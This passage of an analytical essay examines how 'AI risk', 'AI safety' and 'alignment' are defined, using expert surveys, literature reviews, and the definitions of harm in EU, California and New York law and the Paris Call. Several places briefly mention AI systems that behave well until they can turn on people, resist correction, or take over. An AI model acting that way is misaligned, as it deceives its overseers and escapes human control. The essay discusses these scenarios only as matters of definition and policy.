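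"Notkilleveryoneism" is also too narrow because it leaves out permanent disempowerment. In principle, a future in which an AI ruled over the survivors would count as success. One commenter warned people not to use the word unless they are confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone.

### How much a narrow definition can protect

Publishing a narrow definition evidently wasn't enough to stop "alignment" from drifting, even though Christiano's was short, well known among specialists and illustrated with examples. People who built language models needed a name for making them useful, and they used the existing term.

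Barnett could fairly object that specialists never agreed on the narrow definition, so the history of "alignment" can't show what would have happened if they had. But even a group as small as Russell and MIRI, who knew one another and chose the word together, found that they meant different things by it. That supports Shah's doubt that a few specialists could settle what everyone else means by "AI risk".

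The history of "alignment" also can't show that a broad definition would have done better. Language models brought money and attention to the subject two years after Christiano's post, and they might have changed the meaning of whatever word researchers were using. To find out how much the definition mattered, one would have to compare many narrowly and broadly defined technical terms that became popular at about the same rate and see which kept their meanings.

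## What evidence is there on how people use these terms?

Much of the argument about "AI risk", "AI safety" and "alignment" relies on what a few people remember or happened to notice. Shah and Barnett had opposite impressions of what outsiders take "AI risk" to mean, and Krueger and Nelson remember the history of "AI safety" differently. Better evidence exists, ranging from four interviews to a survey of 2,778 researchers that randomly varied its wording. Most of it concerns what people believe or publish about AI, so it shows only indirectly what they mean by these terms.

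### Four interviews

In the four interviews in Shah's newsletter, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spoke to Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Shah himself. Shah noticed that all four had argued about technical accidents, and took this as fairly strong evidence that people now understand "AI risk" to mean such accidents.

Rohin Shah's summaries support the observation. The arguments for doom that Christiano considered involve an AI system that behaves well until it can get away with turning on people. Hanson discussed what happens when an AI agent is much smarter than the person it works for. Races between developers came up mainly as something that could make accidents more likely.

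This is weak evidence about what other people mean, because there were only four interviewees and one was Shah, whose own usage can't confirm Shah's view of everyone else's. Dai suggested two other explanations: the interviewers' questions may have pointed towards technical accidents, and specialists in such accidents would naturally think of them first. A researcher could spend a whole interview on rogue AI and still agree that a pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI would be an AI risk.

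Dai also pointed out that nobody had previously objected to Dai's broad use of the term. This evidence is no stronger, because readers rarely object to a word when they can guess its meaning from context, and they may not notice when they guess wrong.

### Counting papers

Reviews of the research literature provide larger samples. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed the references in 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted these by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier unreliable. Papers on existential risk were in the smallest group, which also included work on AI systems that modify themselves or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that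 people are wrong to associate AI safety mainly with existential risk.

Their method partly guaranteed this result. They searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and required each paper to give safe AI as a motivation. A paper on classifying blurry photographs could pass both tests even if its authors never called their work "AI safety". The review left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, where much of the writing about extinction appears.

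*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines an AI safety community through its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It finds that the community's foundations are the study of existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The study helps explain how a computer science student might go from a reading group to a job in AI safety. But because Ahmed and colleagues selected the community by its interest in these ideas, their study can't show how many people who use the phrase "AI safety" belong to it.

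A third approach is to look at who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) narrowed 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442, using lists of safety and ethics keywords and then a language model. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. In the resulting network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels had been random.

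That is good evidence that the two groups mostly write separately, but the 83.1% figure makes the division look cleaner than it is. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had work that matched both keyword lists. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two supposed camps overlap and disagree internally, and that dividing people this way leaves out many other views.

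Co-authorship also doesn't show what people mean by a term. Two people who have never met may use "AI risk" in the same sense, and Russell and MIRI meant different things by "alignment" even though they worked on it together. Citations would at least show whether safety and ethics researchers read each other's work, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use them because people cite papers for too many different reasons.

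| Study | How it identified AI safety | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" | A broad field, mostly concerned with current systems |
| Ahmed and colleagues | A community interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk | A field founded on those ideas |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers with keywords such as "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem" | A field largely separate from AI ethics |

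All three studies needed a working definition of AI safety before they could examine it, and the first two found roughly the field they had selected. Work on catastrophic risks has the same problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the literature's coverage and categorization of these risks "fairly subjective". A better way to learn how people use "AI safety" would be to collect sentences that contain the phrase and ask readers which harms each writer had in mind.

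### Measuring a word's breadth

With enough text, a computer can do part of this job. For each occurrence of a word, a program looks at the surrounding words and produces a vector, which is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Occurrences in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which means roughly that the contexts have nothing in common. The word's breadth in a given period is the average distance between its occurrences:

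B = average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of occurrences

where θ is the angle between the two arrows in a pair.

Suppose four articles from 2010 all use "AI risk" in passages about machines that escape human control, and their arrows all point the same way. Every pair has a distance of 0, so B is 0. In 2025, two articles use the term that way and two use it in passages about terrorists, and the arrows for the two uses are at right angles. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so B is 4/6, or about 0.67.

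In 2019, Ekaterina Vylomova and colleagues studied concept creep by comparing the contexts in which words appeared across decades of psychology journal abstracts. They found signs that several harm-related words had broadened, including "addiction", which had spread from drugs to gaming and the internet.

The method cannot distinguish breadth from ambiguity, which is an important weakness for the dispute over "AI risk". "Bat" would get a high score because it occurs near words about both caves and cricket. In the example above, the four writers in 2025 might share Dai's broad definition, or they might form two groups that each use a different narrow one, and B would be 0.67 either way. Researchers could partly solve this problem by calculating B separately for LessWrong, policy reports and newspapers. If the score were low within each but high for all of them together, the term would probably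 be ambiguous. No such score measures vagueness, because a word can appear in very similar contexts and still have many borderline cases.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, applied a related technique to 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. They turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector, so they compared papers rather than uses of a phrase. Over the years, the safety papers became more similar to the average ethics paper, but the ethics papers showed no comparable shift towards the average safety paper.

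This change could have occurred because safety researchers took up more of the social harms that ethics researchers study. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, though that alone wouldn't obviously explain why the change was one-sided. They also gathered many of the safety papers from the websites of particular laboratories and institutes, so a change in which of these were publishing could look like a change in the whole field. Their result is about the subjects of papers, and it could hold even if every author used "AI safety" in the same sense throughout.

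### What experts know and worry about

Surveys can ask people directly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. The survey asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or have only heard of it |
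|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the idea that most goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI's goal) | 8% | 77% |

The study's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

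These figures matter for Barnett's proposal because instrumental convergence is part of the standard argument that an AI accident could be existential. Even if everyone agreed to use "AI risk" only for accidents, most of these experts would not know that argument well, so they might understand the definition and still find the danger hard to believe.

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the correlation could equally arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

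Before reading any of the survey's material on AI safety, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. Field didn't ask them why. They may have thought the risks were real but exaggerated, or they may have thought of rogue superintelligence when they read one statement and of terrorists or wars when they read the other.

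Some of the written answers are more revealing. Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent said people wrongly believe that the risk comes from rogue AI, when slow structural harms accumulate from things like fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". These two experts evidently expect other people to think of rogue AI, as Shah did, but their own idea of catastrophic risk is broader. Field published only a selection of the answers, so it is unclear how common this combination is.

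A larger study found that experts' concerns vary widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%.

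So there is no single danger that most experts would think of when they hear "AI risk", at least over a five-year period. But someone may worry most about disinformation and still use "AI risk" to mean extinction, so people's worries are an imperfect guide to what they mean by the term.

### When two people both say 10%

Differences in meaning cause the most problems when a survey asks for a probability. Suppose Anna and Ben both put "AI risk" at 10%, but Anna means only takeover by a misaligned AI, while Ben means takeover, misuse and social causes combined.

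*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports 2021 responses from 75 of the 135 researchers contacted. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI taking control, and the remaining two were war and misuse. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a total of 50%.

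If Ben agrees with that median, half of his 10% is takeover. If Anna does too, her 10% for takeover is only half of the total danger as she sees it. Assuming that only one of these catastrophes can happen, their views are:

| | Answer to the survey | Takeover | Misuse and social causes | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

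The survey would report an average of 10%, which is too high for takeover and too low for all causes. It would also show Anna and Ben in perfect agreement, even though one thinks AI is twice as dangerous as the other does. A donor might expect a project that halves the risk of takeover to lower it by 5 percentage points, but based on Anna and Ben's actual views, the project would lower it by 3.75.

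The error could be much larger. For each scenario, at least one respondent in the 2021 survey gave it 70% or more. If Ben thought misuse made up 70% of the danger, his figure for takeover would be at most 3%.

Shah's summaries of the four interviews include three estimates that come to about 10%, but each is of something different. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe without extra work by longtermists, which leaves 10%. Gleave thought there was about a 10% chance that making AI safe is as hard as MIRI suggests. Listing all three as estimates of "AI risk" would wrongly suggest that Christiano, Shah and Gleave closely agreed.

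The problem also makes old surveys hard to compare with new ones. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a commenter tried to compare its estimates with those from a conference on global catastrophic risks held around 2008. Participants at the conference had estimated only the chance that "superintelligent AI" would cause extinction by 2100. The commenter had to judge whether they thought other dangers from AI added much from a rough impression of what such researchers cared about at the time.

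A written definition doesn't always prevent confusion. The 2021 survey defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. The survey's organizers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but couldn't tell whether respondents had understood this. Another reader complained that the definition combined the dangers of using AI too much with those of using it too little. Asking for a separate probability for each cause would have avoided most of these problems.

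### Changing the wording

The best evidence comes from a survey that gave different wordings to different people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. Each person who answered a question about extinction saw one of three versions:

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Responses | Median | Mean |
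|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about control is close to the narrow reading of "AI risk", and the question about "future AI advances" is close to the wide one. Every catastrophe that results from losing control of advanced AI also results from advances in AI, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. But respondents gave higher probabilities for the narrower question. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues found the same medians of 5% and 10% in a smaller survey in 2022.

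Perhaps the narrower question made catastrophe easier to imagine by describing a specific way for things to go wrong. Either way, respondents to the broader question don't seem to have added up the probabilities of accidents, misuse and social causes. A survey can use a broad definition without getting answers that take all of it into account. This supports Barnett to some extent, because the narrower wording brought to mind a danger that the broader wording left out or played down. It also supports Dai's advice, since the wording that worked better was more specific and never used the phrase "AI risk".

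Answers to other questions in the survey suggest that people are sensitive to small changes in vocabulary. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues aren't sure what explains the gap, since the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

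Comparisons between surveys are much less informative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a version of the "future AI advances" question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. But the audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing in a number, their question had an extra word ("unimpeded"), and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Nobody can tell how much of the difference, if any, came from the wording.

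Grace and colleagues also ran, in effect, a small test of broadening a term. They asked respondents how much society should prioritize "AI safety research", defined as research aimed mainly at minimizing potential risks from AI. Some respondents saw a list of examples that included long-term existential risks, and others saw the same list plus research on reducing bias in AI models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would welcome this addition, and Yudkowsky would presumably object.

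Which list the 1,329 respondents saw made no detectable difference to their answers. The average gap between the two groups was 0.03 standard deviations. If about half of the respondents saw each list, the true effect is unlikely to be much more than 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, which is small. Overall, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

However, the shorter list already included policy research on how to maximize AI's benefits to the public, so the experiment compared a broad definition with a slightly broader one. Testing Barnett's view would require giving some respondents a definition limited to technical accidents.

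### The five predictions

None of this work directly tests any of the five harms that Barnett predicted. Some of it comes close:

| Predicted harm | Nearest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear conversation | Readers of two surveys had to guess or argue about which dangers the answers covered | Whether people would misunderstand a narrow convention less often |
| A buzzword | Safety papers have become more like ethics papers | Whether "AI risk" tells listeners less than it used to, and whether a wider definition is the cause |
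| Terminator coverage | None | Whether journalists write differently about AI when researchers define the risk broadly |
| Treating all projects as equally worthwhile | Experts chose different priorities from a single list of 24 risks | Whether donors and other outsiders can also tell the risks apart |
| Distrust from machine learning researchers | Adding bias to the examples of safety research did not reduce support for it | Whether researchers would trust the field more under a narrow definition |

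The survey by Grace and colleagues does show distrust that needs explaining. About 55% of the 671 researchers they asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify which concerns, so some respondents may have been thinking of scenarios like the one in The Terminator and others of unemployment.

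These researchers take seriously many of the dangers that the narrow reading excludes. When Grace and colleagues asked about specific scenarios, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same proportion said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. So LeCun and Zador are not unusual in worrying about misuse. This makes Barnett's prediction about distrust less plausible, though a researcher could worry about engineered viruses and still distrust anyone who called them an "AI risk".

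## Can people act on a broad definition?

Governments and companies often have to act on broad terms whether or not scholars approve of them, and what they do with these terms is another test of Barnett's fears. Scholars of war and peace had a similar debate in the 1990s about whether "security" should include protection from hunger and disease.

### "Security" and "human security"

During the Cold War, specialists in security studies worked mainly on how states threaten, use and control military force. When others proposed adding non-military dangers, the political scientist Stephen Walt objected in a 1991 survey, "The Renaissance of Security Studies". He argued that by this logic pollution, disease, child abuse and recessions would all be threats to security. He said that defining the field that way would "destroy its intellectual coherence" and make each of these problems harder to solve.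 Walt accepted that such things can threaten states and individuals, but pointed out that the danger of war had not gone away.

His claim about coherence is plausible, since someone who studies missiles and someone who studies malaria need different training. It is less clear why the problems would become harder to solve. A virologist doesn't get worse at making vaccines when a political scientist calls an epidemic a security threat. The label would have to do harm in some other way, for example if a ministry moved money from vaccines to soldiers because it associates security with soldiers.

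The United Nations Development Programme greatly broadened the term "security" in 1994. In its report on "human security", it complained that the potential for conflict between states had shaped the concept for too long, as E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty* recounts. According to Roznai's *The Insecurity of Human Security* (2014), the new concept aimed to protect individuals rather than the state, and to protect them from hunger, natural disaster and poverty as well as from armies.

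In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He thought it gave little help to policymakers who have to choose between competing goals. Suppose a minister can pay either to provide clean water or to disarm a militia. Both would improve human security, so the minister can't use the concept to choose between them. Paris also suspected that the ambiguity helped the term's supporters, because it held together a coalition of governments, aid agencies and campaigners who wanted different things. He proposed keeping "human security" as a label for a broad category of research.

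Defenders of human security answered one of Paris's two complaints better than the other. In 2004 the journal Security Dialogue published short comments on the concept from 21 scholars. One of them, Taylor Owen, proposed including threats by severity, whatever their cause. A flood, an epidemic or a war would count once it was bad enough to threaten the "vital core" of people's lives. This makes it easier to say what the term excludes. But a threshold doesn't rank the problems that qualify, and the minister's two projects might both qualify. Others preferred to limit the causes, and the Human Security Report of 2005 covered only violence.

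Governments began using the term "human security" before scholars agreed on what it meant. Keith Krause, who studies international security in Geneva, thought the approach was significant because policymakers had adopted its language. Canada, Norway and ten other states formed a Human Security Network in 1999. In 2012 the UN General Assembly agreed on a common understanding of the term, which was still very broad but ruled out using human security to justify force. Human security never replaced national security as the main concern of defence ministries.

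Supporters of the term "human security" often cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as an achievement. The treaty bans a particular kind of weapon and gives each member four years to destroy its stockpiles and ten to clear its minefields, so members can comply without a precise definition of "human security". The term may not deserve much credit, since the campaign against landmines began before the 1994 report. But the treaty shows that people who use a vague general term can still write precise rules.

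### How laws and companies define the harm

Lawmakers who write laws about AI face the choice that divided Owen from his critics. They can limit the causes that a definition covers, set a minimum severity, or do both.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in Recital 110 range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

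The Act does give a number elsewhere, but it measures computing power. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A company can therefore find out fairly easily whether it probably has duties under the Act, but working out which harms those duties concern is harder.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, narrows this down. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must always assess four risks:

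- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, using a longer list that ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarizes as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The code answers part of Roland Paris's complaint about priorities, because a company with little time knows where to start. Each company must still decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

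California uses numerical thresholds to define the risks covered by its law on advanced AI, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that this harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a cyberattack counts only if it happens without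 meaningful human intervention.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives its threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version instead uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California.

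Companies can set the threshold much higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### One attack, several answers

Suppose a criminal gang uses an advanced AI model to attack a group of hospitals. The model finds a flaw in the hospitals' software and writes code to exploit it. The gang chooses the target, checks the code and launches the attack. Forty patients die because doctors can't use their equipment, but nobody else is seriously hurt. The attack also destroys $2 billion worth of data and machinery.

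Most of these definitions cover risks that developers must plan for in advance, so it is useful to ask whether developers would have to plan for attacks like this one.

| Definition | Is the attack covered? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | Probably | There is no minimum number of deaths, but the danger must be specific to the most capable models |
| Cyber offence, EU code of practice | Yes, if the model was a real help | The code names this risk and includes attacks that people direct |
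| Catastrophic risk, California | No | The damage is large enough, but people directed the attack |
| Catastrophic risk, New York from 2027 | No | The definition is the same as California's |
| Critical harm, New York's earlier text | No | This also required the model to act without meaningful human intervention |
| Malicious use, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | The report includes harm of any severity |
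| Severe harm, OpenAI in April 2025 | No | The attack is far too small |

The attack also counts as an AI risk only on the all-harms reading. The narrow reading excludes it because the gang wanted the harm, and the wide reading excludes it because humanity would recover.

California's definition excludes the attack because the model did none of the things on the law's list. The harm was large enough to qualify, since the $2 billion in damage is sufficient by itself, even though the 40 deaths fall short of the threshold of 50. Summaries of the law often mention only deaths, but serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so the attack would have passed that test too if 11 patients had survived with serious injuries. If the gang had told an AI agent to extort money from somebody, and the agent had picked the hospitals and attacked them unsupervised, developers in California would have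 to plan for such an attack.

This distinction isn't based on how bad the outcome is. A terrorist who gets expert help from a model to release a pathogen is covered, even though a person is in charge throughout, but a hacker who gets equally good help from the same model is not. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model had given precise instructions for them. The gang's attack would probably have met that definition. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

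The numbers are the clearest part of the law, but its definitions are still vague in other places. If a member of the gang approved each of the agent's steps without reading it, a court might struggle to decide whether that was "meaningful" human intervention. If half of the $2 billion was income the hospitals lost while closed, lawyers could argue about whether it counts as a loss of property.

Which laws apply also depends on the model the gang used. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. European law would presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations posed systemic risks, but California's law would not apply to it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers only five to eight companies.

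The definitions haven't necessarily failed. Someone who hacks a hospital is a criminal under any of them, and a legislature may reasonably want AI companies to concentrate on dangers that other laws don't address. The two state laws also require definite actions, which someone at an AI company can take without deciding what "AI risk" means. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, while New York gives them 72 hours.

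The thresholds are the result of bargaining. According to an Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people. Legislators later reduced it to 50 without having learned anything new about catastrophes.

### Harms that never become an incident

A threshold for a single incident works well for explosions, epidemics and cyberattacks, but it can miss harms that accumulate. Suppose a popular AI model gives slightly bad financial advice to two million people, and each loses $1,000. The total loss is $2 billion, the same as in the attack on the hospitals, but it comes from millions of conversations over several years, and the model did none of the things on California's list.

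Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI, is a more serious omission. It could happen without anyone dying or any transaction being illegal, so it could be an existential catastrophe and still not be a "catastrophic risk" under California's law. The law therefore leaves out something that the wide reading includes, even though the law's threshold is far lower.

Lawmakers deliberately left some other harms out of the RAISE Act. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state laws and bills on AI deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, whereas the RAISE Act deals with catastrophe. This division is sensible, and it answers Albergotti's worry about giving one agency every problem. It works less well for disempowerment, which is neither consumer deception nor a sudden disaster.

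The European definition is better in principle because it includes effects on "the society as a whole". A company could treat the loss of human influence as a systemic risk and look for signs of it. But the company would get little help deciding how much loss is too much, and it might prefer to spend its time on the four risks it must always assess.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a related limitation. It tracked only dangers that were measurable and whose effects were either instantaneous or irremediable. Disempowerment could well be irremediable, but the framework might still exclude it because there is no accepted way to measure how much influence humanity has left.

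Slow harms can have thresholds, though. Air pollution rarely kills anyone in a single incident, but the European Union limits the average concentration of fine particles over a year. It can do this because scientists can measure the particles and estimate how many people they kill. For disempowerment, a government might track the share of its decisions that officials could still reverse, or how long its ministries could operate without AI. These measures would be crude, and a country could do well on both while its citizens lost influence in some other way. But officials could use them to notice some problems while there was still time to act.

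### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies that day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the additions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

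The declaration concentrates on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on misaligned or increasingly autonomous models, including the loss of control over them. It does not mention bias or unemployment. Its definition of AI risk is therefore not especially broad, being close to California's list and much narrower than the EU's definition.

However, it sets no deadlines and no common limits on these risks. The signatories want to share information about "serious" cyber incidents without specifying how many deaths or how much damage would make an incident serious. The attack on the hospitals would surely qualify, but a smaller attack might not, and each signatory could decide for itself. Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so they could decide that a test is not appropriate.

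Some of the promises are weak for a different reason, which is that they don't require the signatories to act. The signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements for reporting incidents, and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Adding a threshold of 50 deaths would clarify which incidents are meant, but it wouldn't create a duty to do anything about them. The commitment on shutdowns is firmer. Developers promise to put in place mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training, and an inspector could check whether these exist.

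But the declaration doesn't give any inspector that job. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the statement would never work without regulators to follow it up, though he had nothing against anything in it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

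An earlier pledge came closer to setting limits. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, 16 companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company could choose its own threshold. The Paris Call mentions these commitments as groundwork but does not replace them with a shared limit.

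### Breadth, missing thresholds or weak political will

A broad definition didn't stop the European Union from passing a law. Its definition of systemic risk is the broadest of the legal ones above, and it comes with binding duties. The Paris Call has a much narrower focus but isn't binding. The breadth of the EU's definition may still make its law harder to enforce.

This explanation also fits poorly with the AI summit held in Paris in February 2025, whose organizers had widened the agenda from safety to "action". If newer concerns had crowded out catastrophe, they should have received the attention. But *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reported that talk of present harms was notably muted too, while leaders announced enormous investments. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blamed national self-interest.

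The lack of clear thresholds explains somewhat more. Britain refused to sign that summit's declaration partly because it lacked "practical clarity", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. If Britain's explanation is sincere, this is the best evidence that vagueness can stop a government from acting. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute that week, apparently in part with the US government in mind. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson thought the British objection sensible and wanted clearer thresholds for when an AI system's abilities should trigger further audits.

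The United States gave nearly the opposite reason, that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A more precise text would hardly have satisfied that objection. A year later, both the United States and China supported a declaration at a summit in Delhi that critics considered too generic to protect the public, as AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported. Neither signed the more specific Paris Call. Two declarations can't establish a pattern, but governments may find it easier to support a text that requires little of them. If so, vague wording results from weak political will as well as causing inaction, much as Roland Paris suspected of "human security".

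SB 1047 also used numerical thresholds to define which models it covered, but it was vetoed. In his veto message, the governor objected that the bill was too narrow. He said it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

New York is the clearest case because its governor changed the definition and the penalties at the same time. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the compromise that followed. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50, which made the definition broader in that respect. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million, from the $10 million that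 IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* gives for the original bill. Legislators had a definition precise enough to act on both before and after the change, and they were bargaining over how much the law should demand of companies and how heavily it should penalize violations.

Political will is therefore the best of the three explanations, but the easiest to misuse. Someone who infers a lack of will from every failure to act can never find a counterexample, and "will" would then explain as little as Sartori thought "group" did. It would be fairer to measure political will separately, for instance by how much companies spent lobbying against a bill or how legislators voted on similar ones. Researchers could collect the many AI bills in American states, record each one's breadth, thresholds and opposition, and see which of these best predicts whether it passed and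 whether anyone enforced it.
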